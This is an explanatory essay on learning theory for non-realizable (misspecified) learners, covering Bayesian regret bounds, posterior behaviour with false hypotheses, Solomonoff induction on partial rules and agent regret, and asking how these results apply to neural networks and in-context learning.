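# Does the theory of non-realizable agents tell us anything about neural networks?

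## Non-realizability and how it could bear on neural networks

In learning theory, a learner is any procedure that takes in data and outputs predictions or actions. Each learner can use only certain descriptions of the world, which make up its hypothesis class. The setting is realizable when the process that generates the data belongs to this class, and non-realizable otherwise. Statisticians call the non-realizable case misspecification. Many classical guarantees about learning assume realizability. Other work studies which guarantees are possible without it, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel in which a hypothesis may describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

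Much of this theory concerns idealized learners that keep an explicit set of hypotheses. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which keep no such set, so it is not obvious that theorems about the idealized learners apply to them at all.

### Hypotheses, priors and regret

The standard idealized learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. When data come in, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that this hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are the posterior. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

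P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Suppose a learner is predicting flips of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and it gives each possibility a prior of one half. The first two flips land heads. The probability of this is 0.25 if the coin is fair and 0.81 if it is biased, so the posterior is about 24% for the fair coin and 76% for the biased one. To predict the next flip, the learner averages the two coins' probabilities of heads using those weights, which gives about 0.81. A predictor that works this way is a Bayesian mixture.

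For a Bayesian learner, realizability means that the prior gives the true process positive probability, however small. (When the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin, no single one has positive probability, so the prior must instead spread some density around the true one.) The condition is attractive because of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, which Gelb (2025) cites in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. By this theorem, the learner's predictions in the realizable setting eventually match the true probabilities of what it goes on to observe. If the true process has prior probability zero, the predictions may never match.

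Regret is how much worse a learner does than the best choice in a stated comparison set. For predictors, the usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the actual outcome gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Regret makes sense even when every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the posterior as the learner's current trust in each. A learner can then predict nearly as well as its best expert even if no expert is right.

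### Why the true world is not among the hypotheses

The simplest reason for non-realizability is size. Byrnes writes in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that an exact model of the universe would have to cover some 10^80 atoms, a few of which make up the computer the learner runs on. The learner's model would therefore have to include a complete model of the learner itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent that plays a video game from outside with one that lives inside the environment it is trying to predict. The first is larger than the game and can hold every possible version of it in mind. The second would need a self-model as big as the whole agent.

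Self-reference is a worse problem than sheer size, which a bigger computer might seem to solve. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No map can be correct, whatever the mapmaker's resources. A learner whose predictions affect what it predicts can be in the same position. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave the everyday example that nobody can reliably tell you what you will do next, because you may listen to the prediction and do the opposite.

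Non-realizability can also arise when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes Alice simulating Bob, who is simulating Alice, which sends Alice into an infinite loop. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Each player's prior should give some probability to how the other players actually behave, but in a game this requirement can be self-contradictory. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who both want to win cannot both predict each other better than chance.

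Another argument is computational and does not depend on paradox. A learner must at least work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each hypothesis must take less computation to run than the learner as a whole. But the world contains things that take as much computation as the learner, including the learner itself. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, which means they give probability one to something false.

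Vinayak Pathak, commenting under Gelb's post, doubted that the computational argument proves so much. Pathak's counterexample is a learner that must decide which of two functions is labelling the graphs it sees (a graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines). One function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either in general. Yet if the learner may choose which graphs to ask about, it can identify the function with one query, by joining every pair of n points and checking whether the label is n or 1. It has then found the true hypothesis without being able to simulate it. Another commenter granted the example but replied that such cases are contrived. A realistic learner would need a class of hypotheses that somebody can write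 down in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. The commenter thought it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions.

The reply seems right about the physical world, though Pathak's example shows that being too complex to simulate is different from being impossible to learn. A related qualification, from Demski and Garrabrant, is that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still be able to work out only a rough approximation of their consequences. In one sense, the true world would then be among its hypotheses. But the agent would not know all the consequences of each hypothesis, as a Bayesian does by definition.

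### A coin that lands in runs of doubling length

How much harm does a false hypothesis class do? It depends on the data, and Gelb has a pair of examples that show how widely the harm can vary. The learner in both assumes that it is watching a coin with some fixed bias, flipped independently each time, and it starts out treating every bias as equally likely. Its predictions then follow Laplace's rule of succession:

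P(next flip is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the "coin" is instead a machine that strictly alternates heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2. The forecast never reflects the alternation, but no other fixed bias would predict better, and 1/2 is the correct long-run frequency of heads.

The second machine produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, each run twice as long as the last. After 15 flips there have been 5 heads and 10 tails. The rule gives tails a probability of (10 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 11/17, about 65%, and the next 16 flips are all heads. The same thing happens at the end of every run:

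| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Forecast for the next flip | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | tails, 3/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | heads, 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails, 11/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads, 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | tails, 43/65 | 64 heads |

The error does not shrink with experience. The forecast for heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, and the forecast for tails at the end of a run of tails is close to 2/3 and gets closer with each run. The learner also takes longer to recover after each switch. In the run of 16 heads, it leans towards tails for the first 5 flips. In the following run of 32 tails, it leans towards heads for the first 11, and in the run of 64 heads after that, it leans towards tails for the first 21.

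The learner grows more confident with more flips, even though it keeps changing its estimate of the coin's bias. Its posterior swings between peaks near 1/3 and 2/3, and the peaks narrow from a standard deviation of 0.11 after 15 flips to 0.015 after 1,023. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of endless oscillation among the problems that can occur without realizability, along with miscalibrated probabilities and bad estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure.

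The learner still does well compared with fixed-bias coins. After 31 flips its total log loss is 21.07, while the best fixed-bias coin, chosen with hindsight, would have lost 19.49, so its regret against fixed-bias coins is only 1.58. A predictor that knew the doubling rule would have lost nothing, so the learner's regret against it is the full 21.07 and keeps growing in proportion to the number of flips. How reassuring a small regret is therefore depends on how good the predictors in the comparison set are.

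### What a neural network does instead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The weights determine which output the network gives for each input, and they start out random.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples and measures its error, which for a language model is usually the log loss on the next word (or fragment of a word). The program then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new batches many times. This is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because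 the examples in each batch are chosen at random.

A trained network can still adapt to its input. If a language model is given several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then an English word alone, it will tend to supply the French. The examples change the model's computation but not its weights, and their effect ends when they are no longer in the input. This is called in-context learning, and it happens on a much shorter timescale than training.

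Neither gradient descent nor in-context learning is literally a Bayesian mixture. A mixture keeps all its hypotheses, however badly some have done, and shifts probability among them, whereas gradient descent keeps one setting of the weights and overwrites it at every step. Nobody writes down a prior, and the program never multiplies one by a likelihood. In-context learning looks a little more like updating because predictions change as evidence comes in, but the network runs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and its design has no dedicated place for hypotheses or their probabilities. Byrnes gives deep Q-learning, which trains networks to act by trial and error, as an example of an algorithm that does not look Bayesian at all.

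### Three ways the theory could still apply

A system that is not built as a Bayesian mixture can still act like one or share some of its properties. Researchers have proposed three such connections. They rest on different evidence, and "hypothesis class" means something different in each.

**The claim about weights** is that training behaves like Bayesian inference over the network's weights. A hypothesis is one complete setting of the weights, and the hypothesis class is everything the architecture can compute. The prior might be the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. An ideal Bayesian would keep every setting and update its probability according to how well it fits the training data. Gradient descent produces only one network, but that network might resemble a random draw from the Bayesian's posterior, in which case theorems about the posterior would also describe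 trained networks. The problem is non-realizable when no setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the training data.

Singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, has theorems of the relevant kind. It predicts that the posterior will sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate model over a more accurate, more complex one, as explained in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape AI systems. But this is a theory of Bayesian learning, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* treats its application to real networks as a separate matter. The claim about weights would therefore also have to show that the theory applies to trained networks. Proofs that relate gradient descent to the posterior bear on this, as do experiments that train many networks and compare the results with what the posterior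 predicts. Such comparisons have to account for the training procedure as well as the architecture. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, argues that it is no longer enough to study a class of functions, because initialization, optimization and data also affect which function the network learns.

**The claim about context** is that a trained network's in-context predictions match those of a Bayesian mixture. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) traces the idea to two proposals from 2022. One explained in-context learning as implicit inference about which hidden concept generated the text. The other trained networks on artificial data from a chosen prior so that they would learn to output the posterior predictions directly.

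The reason to expect a match is short. Suppose that each training sequence comes about in two steps: chance picks a task θ from some distribution π, and the task then generates the data x₁, x₂ and so on. A network that has seen the first t − 1 items must put probabilities on the next. On average over all the tasks, the log loss is lowest when those probabilities are

Σ_θ P(θ | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) · P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, θ),

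which is the Bayesian mixture over tasks with π as its prior. The training objective is thus at its minimum when the network gives the mixture's answers, as *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) also notes, and this holds whatever goes on inside. Hypotheses on this account are the tasks in the training data, and the hypothesis class belongs to the data more than to the network. Realizability becomes a question about whether training covered the task at hand. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, and one condition of the theorem is that π gives that task positive weight.

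The argument leaves out that real training only approaches the minimum. Take a network trained on sequences from fixed-bias coins, with all biases equally likely. The ideal predictor for that training set is Laplace's rule, so the claim about context implies that the network, shown runs of doubling length, should give tails a probability of 11/17 after 15 flips and make the rest of the learner's mistakes as well. But training would produce the first 31 flips of that sequence only about once in 1.4 billion tries, so a network could make quite different predictions on it and hardly raise its average loss. Only an experiment can show whether a trained network makes the learner's mistakes.

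The experiment has to use data for which someone can calculate the right answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that nobody knows the true posterior for natural-language tasks, so tests on them cannot separate Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorized templates. Researchers therefore rely on artificial tasks and small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), for instance, reports a gap of less than 0.01 between a transformer and the Bayesian mixture over 1,000 regression prompts. Even a close match in outputs would not show how the transformer computes them, since a rival line of theory describes it as running an ordinary statistical algorithm, such as gradient descent, on the examples in its input.

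**The claim about behaviour** is that any system with low regret must have certain properties, however it works internally and whether or not it resembles a mixture. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove a result of this type in *General agents need world models* (2025). They show that any agent that can generalize to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract the model from the agent's choices alone. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can reach, the more accurate the model has to be.

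Kosoy holds a strong version of the claim. Byrnes had suggested that a Bayesian agent might serve as a benchmark, with theorems showing how far a different algorithm falls short of it. Kosoy replied in a comment on the post that any reasonable algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) must have regret that vanishes in the limit, averaged over some natural prior. Kosoy includes algorithms that use neural networks, and adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence.

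An argument of this form needs a theorem showing that low regret implies the property in question, and evidence that a given network's regret is in fact low. The theorem can be proved mathematically, but the regret has to be measured against a stated set of tasks or environments. That set now serves as the hypothesis class, which is part of the analysis and need not correspond to anything in the network. Theorems are also scarcer for reinforcement learning, where they would matter most for agents. Kosoy describes the non-realizable theory of prediction as rich and that of reinforcement learning as much less developed.

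Whether the coin-trained network is in a non-realizable setting when it meets the doubling runs depends on which of the three meanings is used. For the claim about context, it is, because no fixed-bias coin behaves like those runs. For the claim about weights, the process to be learned is the one that produced the training data, and some setting of the weights may well reproduce Laplace's rule almost perfectly. The doubling runs come after training and don't affect the posterior over weights. For the claim about behaviour, the answer depends on what the analyst compares the network with. If the network follows Laplace's rule, its regret after 31 flips is 1.58 against the fixed-bias coins and 21.07 against any set that includes the doubling rule.

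## Proofs about prediction when every hypothesis is false

Mathematicians can prove a good deal about prediction without assuming that any hypothesis is true, as long as the learner's predictions don't affect the data. This condition holds for a weather forecaster but not for a central bank, whose forecasts change the economy it is forecasting. This section covers only cases where the condition holds.

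### A regret bound for any sequence

A Bayesian mixture never does much worse than the best of its hypotheses, whatever the data. To see why, let w_k be the prior weight of hypothesis k, and let P_k(x) be the probability that it gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of its predictions for each item in turn. The mixture's probability for the same sequence is the weighted average

P_mix(x) = w_1 · P_1(x) + w_2 · P_2(x) + …

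No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and P_mix(x) ≥ w_k · P_k(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a statement about total log loss:

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis k + log(1/w_k)

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives this proof. It assumes nothing about where x came from, so it holds even if x comes from a process outside the hypothesis class, or from an adversary who knows how the mixture works and picks the worst sequence for it.

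Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to 1,000 hypotheses. Its regret against the best of them is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, where one bit is the loss from giving a probability of 50% to what happened. This limit applies to the whole sequence, so over a million predictions the regret averages at most about 0.00001 bits per prediction. The regret reaches the limit only if the other 999 hypotheses gave the sequence a probability of zero. If 100 hypotheses tie for best, it is at most about 3.3 bits. A million equally weighted hypotheses would raise the limit only to about 20 bits. The bound does not cover a continuum of hypotheses, such as all the coin biases behind Laplace's rule, where the regret can grow slowly with the amount of data.

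The bound is relative, so if every hypothesis predicts badly, the mixture may too. It also covers only the total loss. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture's predictions need not converge to the right answers, even if those of some hypothesis do.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the data are all ones, and the learner has two hypotheses with equal prior weights. The "steady" hypothesis gives a one a probability of 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, converging to 1. The "lapsing" hypothesis gives a one a probability of 1 at every step except steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives 1/2. As the sequence grows, the probabilities that the two hypotheses give it shrink at almost the same rate. The posterior for the lapsing hypothesis is 2/3 just before each lapse and about 1/2 just after. The mixture's probability for a one therefore drops to 0.63 at step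 8, and to about 2/3 at step 1,024 and every later power of two. The mixture's total regret against the steady hypothesis never exceeds one bit, but its posterior and predictions never settle.

### Where the posterior goes

Theorems can say more about the posterior if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution P*. They measure how far a hypothesis P is from P* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

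D(P* ‖ P) = Σ_x P*(x) · log( P*(x) / P(x) )

This is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with P instead of the truth. Over many observations, each hypothesis's total loss grows at a rate set by its divergence. The posterior odds between two hypotheses depend on the difference between their total losses, so the odds in favour of the nearer one grow exponentially. For example, a learner might observe flips of a fair coin but consider only a 40% and a 70% chance of heads. The divergences are 0.020 and 0.087 (in natural logarithms), so the log-odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis rise by an average of 0.067 per flip. After 100 flips, they average about 6.7, or odds of roughly 800 to 1, so the learner is nearly certain of a false hypothesis because the other one predicts worse.

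*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved a general version. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the set of hypotheses nearest the truth in this sense, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The carrier may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for classes too rich to describe with finitely many parameters. It also showed that how fast the posterior converges depends on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies close to the nearest points.

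This can happen with only two hypotheses, if they are equally far from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner's only hypotheses are a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, with equal prior weights. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log-odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log-odds are therefore 0.405 times the lead of heads over tails, which is a random walk. A lead of 12 either way makes the learner more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, and leads of that size are common in a long run of flips.

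| Fair flips so far | Chance that the learner is over 99% sure of one coin | Chance that its forecast is between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.24% |

This random walk returns to zero infinitely often, so the learner keeps changing which hypothesis it favors, though it tends to take longer and longer to do so. It rarely forecasts the correct probability, 0.5, even though an equal blend of its two hypotheses would give exactly that. After 10,000 flips, its total log loss is on average about 189 higher than that of a forecaster who always says 0.5. The regret bound still holds because it compares the learner only with its two hypotheses, and the learner's regret against each is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

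### The same two coins under gradient descent

Gradient descent can choose the blend by adjusting a mixing weight v, which starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and gives the forecast p = 0.4 · (1 − v) + 0.6 · v. After each flip, v moves a small step in the direction that would have lowered the log loss on that flip. With step size s, a head raises v by 0.2s/p and a tail lowers it by 0.2s/(1 − p). At a forecast of 0.6, these changes are 0.33s and 0.5s. Heads and tails are equally common, so v drifts down from there until the forecast reaches 0.5, where the two changes are equal in size. With a step size of 0.01, the forecast then fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

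The two procedures start from the same pair of coins but use the weights differently. A Bayesian weight is the probability that a single coin produced all the data, so the evidence from each flip multiplies until one coin dominates. Gradient descent adjusts the weights toward the blend that predicts best. A theorem about Bayesian updating therefore need not hold for a system trained to minimize loss, even when both use the same hypotheses and the same loss. Gradient descent is not the better method in general, since a Bayesian who added a fair coin to the hypotheses would put nearly all the weight on it within about a thousand flips.

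Whether such a theorem applies to a neural network depends on which facts about the predictor its proof uses. The regret bound concerns only total loss, so any predictor whose total loss on a sequence exceeds the mixture's by at most c satisfies the same bound plus c on that sequence, regardless of its internal workings. The endless switching between coins comes from the updating rule, so a predictor with low loss need not show it.

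The claim about weights and the claim about context also lead to different predictions in the two-coin case. If a network trains directly on flips of a fair coin and can output 0.5, gradient descent will push it towards 0.5, so there is no reason to expect the switching. If half its training sequences instead come from the 40% coin and half from the 60% coin, the Bayesian mixture has the lowest possible loss. A network that comes close to that minimum and is then given fair flips should become nearly sure of each coin in turn within a single input. This is a fairer test than the runs of doubling length, because training covers such sequences reasonably well. A given sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails is about an eighth as probable in training as it is under a fair coin. The ratio falls quickly for longer inputs, to around one in a billion at 1,000 flips, where we could infer little about the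 network's answers from its training.

### Rules that cover only part of the data

In many problems, only part of the data follows a rule that the learner could find. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a program that sees images of characters and must name each character. A simple rule may link the images to the names even if nobody could write down the process that produces the images. The paper studies a simplified version of this problem, a sequence in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits correctly.

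The learner is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs in which a program k bits long has a weight of about 2^−k. No computer can run it exactly. If a computable process generates the data, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. But there may be no computable process that generates arbitrary odd-numbered bits, so the whole sequence can be non-realizable even though the even-numbered bits are trivial to predict.

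The regret bound does not settle whether the mixture predicts the even bits well. The obvious program to compare it with predicts that each even bit will copy the odd bit before it, and gives 50% to each value of every odd bit. That program loses a full bit at every odd position, so the mixture could make mistakes on the even bits and still match its total loss by doing better on the odd ones.

This does happen in small classes. Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random" and "the odd bits are 0 and the even bits are random", and sees only zeros. The two hypotheses do equally well over each pair of bits. But just before every even position, the learner has seen one more zero at an odd position, which makes the hypothesis that the odd bits are 0 twice as likely as the other. It therefore gives the next zero a probability of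 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, and it does so for ever, although every even bit so far has been 0. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online essay, describes a worse case, in which the odd bits spell out, in Morse code, a warning that some later even bit will break the rule that even bits are 0, with a new warning each time the last one turns out to be false.

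Lattimore and colleagues proved that Solomonoff induction does not keep failing in this way. If a computable rule correctly gives the bits at certain positions, the probability that the learner assigns to those bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are. Their proof takes every program whose output breaks the rule and cuts off the output at the first break. These programs then behave like programs that print one finite string and stop. Specifying where to stop takes extra information, and as the sequence grows, the share of weight held by such programs, among all programs that have printed the same bits so far, shrinks toward zero.

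The theorem requires the learner to rescale its probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. The raw probabilities add up to less than one because some programs halt or loop forever without printing another bit. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it. Without rescaling, the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1 on this sequence, because the mixture keeps giving substantial weight to the sequence ending.

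Their proof also relied on an unpublished result by other mathematicians and gave no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of that result and proved bounds in a different way. The learner's error at a position is the probability it gives to the wrong bit. They showed that the squares of the errors at the positions covered by the rule have a finite sum, so the errors must shrink to zero, which gives the 2011 theorem again. The sum of the errors can still grow to infinity, though slowly, but if the whole sequence follows a k-bit program, the sum is at most about 0.69k.

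The known bound for partial rules also gets much weaker as k grows, because the limit on the sum of squares roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether this growth is necessary, but they proved a bound that grows only polynomially for classifiers that run within a fixed time limit. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple but any realistic description of which films turn up would be very complex.

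### The noisy version

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule is random. Suppose each even bit is 0 with a probability of 0.9, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are again arbitrary. For ordinary Solomonoff induction, nobody has proved or disproved that the probability it assigns to an even bit being 0 converges to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think it unlikely that the theorem extends to random rules, whereas *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that it does.

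Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, settled the question for a modified learner and says that the ordinary case remains unresolved. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the same oracle. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a contradiction. With the oracle, a program can compute the forecasts of a mixture over all such programs, so a hypothesis built from those forecasts belongs to the mixture's own class. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the mixture also belongs to its own class, but no program can compute its forecasts, so a hypothesis that copies some of them need not be in the class. Sterkenburg traces the reason the forecasts are uncomputable to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a simple program can generate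 a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%, so a predictor that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable.

The difficulty with the regret bound goes away if hypotheses can use the mixture's forecasts. Kusum constructs a hybrid hypothesis that gives 0.9 to a zero at the even positions and copies the mixture's forecasts at the odd ones. The mixture's total loss can exceed the hybrid's by at most a constant. Their losses at the odd positions are identical, so the mixture cannot offset excess loss on the even bits with gains on the odd ones. The total excess loss on the even bits is therefore bounded, so the mixture's forecasts there must approach 0.9 with probability one.

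The argument also works for rules that give only a range, such as "the chance of a zero here is between 0.3 and 0.6". Such a range is a simple credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions used when no single distribution is justified. For a rule whose shortest description has K bits, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted ranges is at most about 0.35 · (K + C), where C does not depend on the rule. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster to learn such partial descriptions, but Kusum's result is about a Bayesian mixture that was not designed for that purpose.

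Kusum proves calibration in a similar way. The two-coin learner is badly calibrated, since it forecasts about 0.6 for long periods in which half the flips are heads. The reflective class contains altered copies of the mixture that shift its forecasts slightly up or down whenever those forecasts fall in a given range. If the mixture's forecasts in that range were persistently too high or too low, one of these copies would beat it by an ever larger margin, which the regret bound rules out. So on every sequence, if the mixture keeps making forecasts in some range, the frequency of ones among those cases ends up within the range or arbitrarily close to it.

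These results all depend on a very rich hypothesis class. The learner with two hypotheses about odd and even bits fails on the simplest partial rule, although it updates by the same formula as Solomonoff induction. A network whose in-context predictions matched a Bayesian mixture over its training tasks might therefore learn partial rules or not, depending on those tasks. We cannot tell which from the theorems, because they assume a class that contains every program and, in Kusum's case, programs with access to an oracle as well.

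### Good log loss with bad predictions

The results so far measure success by log loss. When the hypotheses are false, a mixture can do well by log loss and badly by another measure. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed this in simulations of regression, the task of predicting a number Y from an input X.

In the simplest simulation, the computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1, and Y is random noise centred on zero. If it lands tails, X and Y are exactly zero. The learner's hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and each assumes that the points scatter around the curve by the same amount everywhere. The right curve is the flat line Y = 0, which is the simplest in the class, and its model has substantial prior weight. The hypotheses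 are wrong only about the noise, which is absent from about half the points. Those points look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the learner should find.

With 100 data points, the Bayesian learner still preferred wavy curves and predicted Y poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points, it predicted very well. In their main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of X, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as data accumulated. In a variant with one model of high but finite dimension, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have needed with a correct model.

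This seems to contradict the theorems that the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypotheses, because the flat line with an intermediate noise level is the nearest hypothesis in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But Grünwald and van Ommen stress that those theorems need considerably stronger conditions than the ones that suffice when the model is correct. They later showed that the standard theorems do not apply to their regression model.

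The cause is what Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, in which the mixture achieves a much better log loss than any single hypothesis in it. The two coins are a simple example of how a mixture can do better than its parts. In the regression, each curve has the same amount of noise at every X, but an average over many wavy curves that all pass close to zero at X = 0 can have a narrow spread there and a wide one elsewhere. That fits the data better than any single hypothesis could. The learner gets its low log loss by keeping weight on curves that are individually wrong, which makes its predictions of Y worse. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayesian inference is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

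For other purposes, they propose learning more slowly from the data:

new posterior ∝ prior × (likelihood)^η

The exponent η is called the learning rate, though it is unrelated to the step size in gradient descent. A value of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at 0 the learner ignores the data. (The "cold posteriors" studied in neural networks raise a similar exponent above 1 instead of lowering it.) SafeBayes chooses η by checking how well different values would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as ordinary Bayes. Cross-validation, which tests a fitted model on held-out data, can also be used to choose η, but the result depends on how predictions are scored. In one of the paper's settings, cross-validation with squared error is close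 to SafeBayes, while cross-validation with log loss does not work. Putting a prior on η and inferring it with Bayes' rule did not help nearly enough either.

The evidence for this failure comes from simulations, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that something similar happens in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. A lower learning rate also doesn't fix every problem caused by false hypotheses. With η fixed at 0.4, the two-coin learner's log-odds still follow a random walk, but in steps of 0.16 instead of 0.405. After 10,000 fair flips, the chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one of its two wrong coins falls only from 91% to 77%.

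## Proofs and simulations about agents that cannot model their environment

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, and it never finds out what its other options would have led to. The guarantees for such agents are weaker than the regret bound for a Bayesian mixture, which holds on any sequence of data. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything observed so far. For an agent, low regret usually means only that in each environment of the hypothesis class, it does nearly as well, on average, as the best policy for that environment. This guarantees nothing about histories that those environments would almost never produce.

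### Low regret with a bad habit

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example that shows how much this leaves open. Suppose an agent has a good action with loss 0 and a bad action with loss 1, and every turn it sees a light that is on or off. The light doesn't affect the loss, so the agent should always take the good action. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, which are environments where the chance of each observation depends only on the action taken that turn. One possible policy is to take the bad action as long as the light has strictly alternated between off and on, and to switch permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks.

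In any bandit, the light soon stops alternating. If the light is on half the time, the policy takes the bad action on 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 turns on average, and the average is at most 2.2 in any other bandit. Over a million turns, that regret is negligible. But if the light always alternates, the true environment lies outside the class and the policy takes the bad action on all million turns. A looser version of the policy, which tolerates occasional breaks in the pattern, also has low regret in bandits, so a little noise in the environment would not prevent this failure.

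A richer class of environments would rule out some habits but not all of them. The alternating light has a simple description with two hidden states, so a class of environments with finitely many hidden states would rule out this habit. The agent could still have a habit that starts when the light is on at exactly the turns whose numbers are square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). Something in the world might well produce that sequence, but every finite-state hypothesis assigns it a probability that shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer.

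The argument applies to Bayesian mixtures, neural networks and lookup tables alike, because it uses nothing about how the agent works inside. Its claim about behaviour is limited, however, since an agent can have low regret on a set of environments and still behave in any way on histories that are rare in all of them. The argument doesn't establish whether training would ever produce such a policy. The essay describes the example as seemingly contrived, since there is no obvious reason for an agent to have this habit, but its aim was to find provable guarantees.

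Requiring more than low regret can rule out some bad actions. One stronger requirement is that the policy be Bayes-optimal, which means it has the lowest possible average regret under a given prior. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Then a Bayes-optimal policy never takes an action that is worse than another whatever comes next, because switching to the better action after any history would lower its expected loss.

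Without that certainty, the guarantee no longer holds. A series of false Morse-code messages, like those in the earlier example about even bits, could promise the agent a long run of pleasant observations if it keeps taking the bad action until a certain turn. If such messages are almost always true under the agent's prior, the Bayes-optimal policy can be to follow them for a sizeable part of the agent's life. This can happen even though none of the agent's hypotheses involves an irreversible mistake and the agent could have learned any one of them if it were true.

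### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

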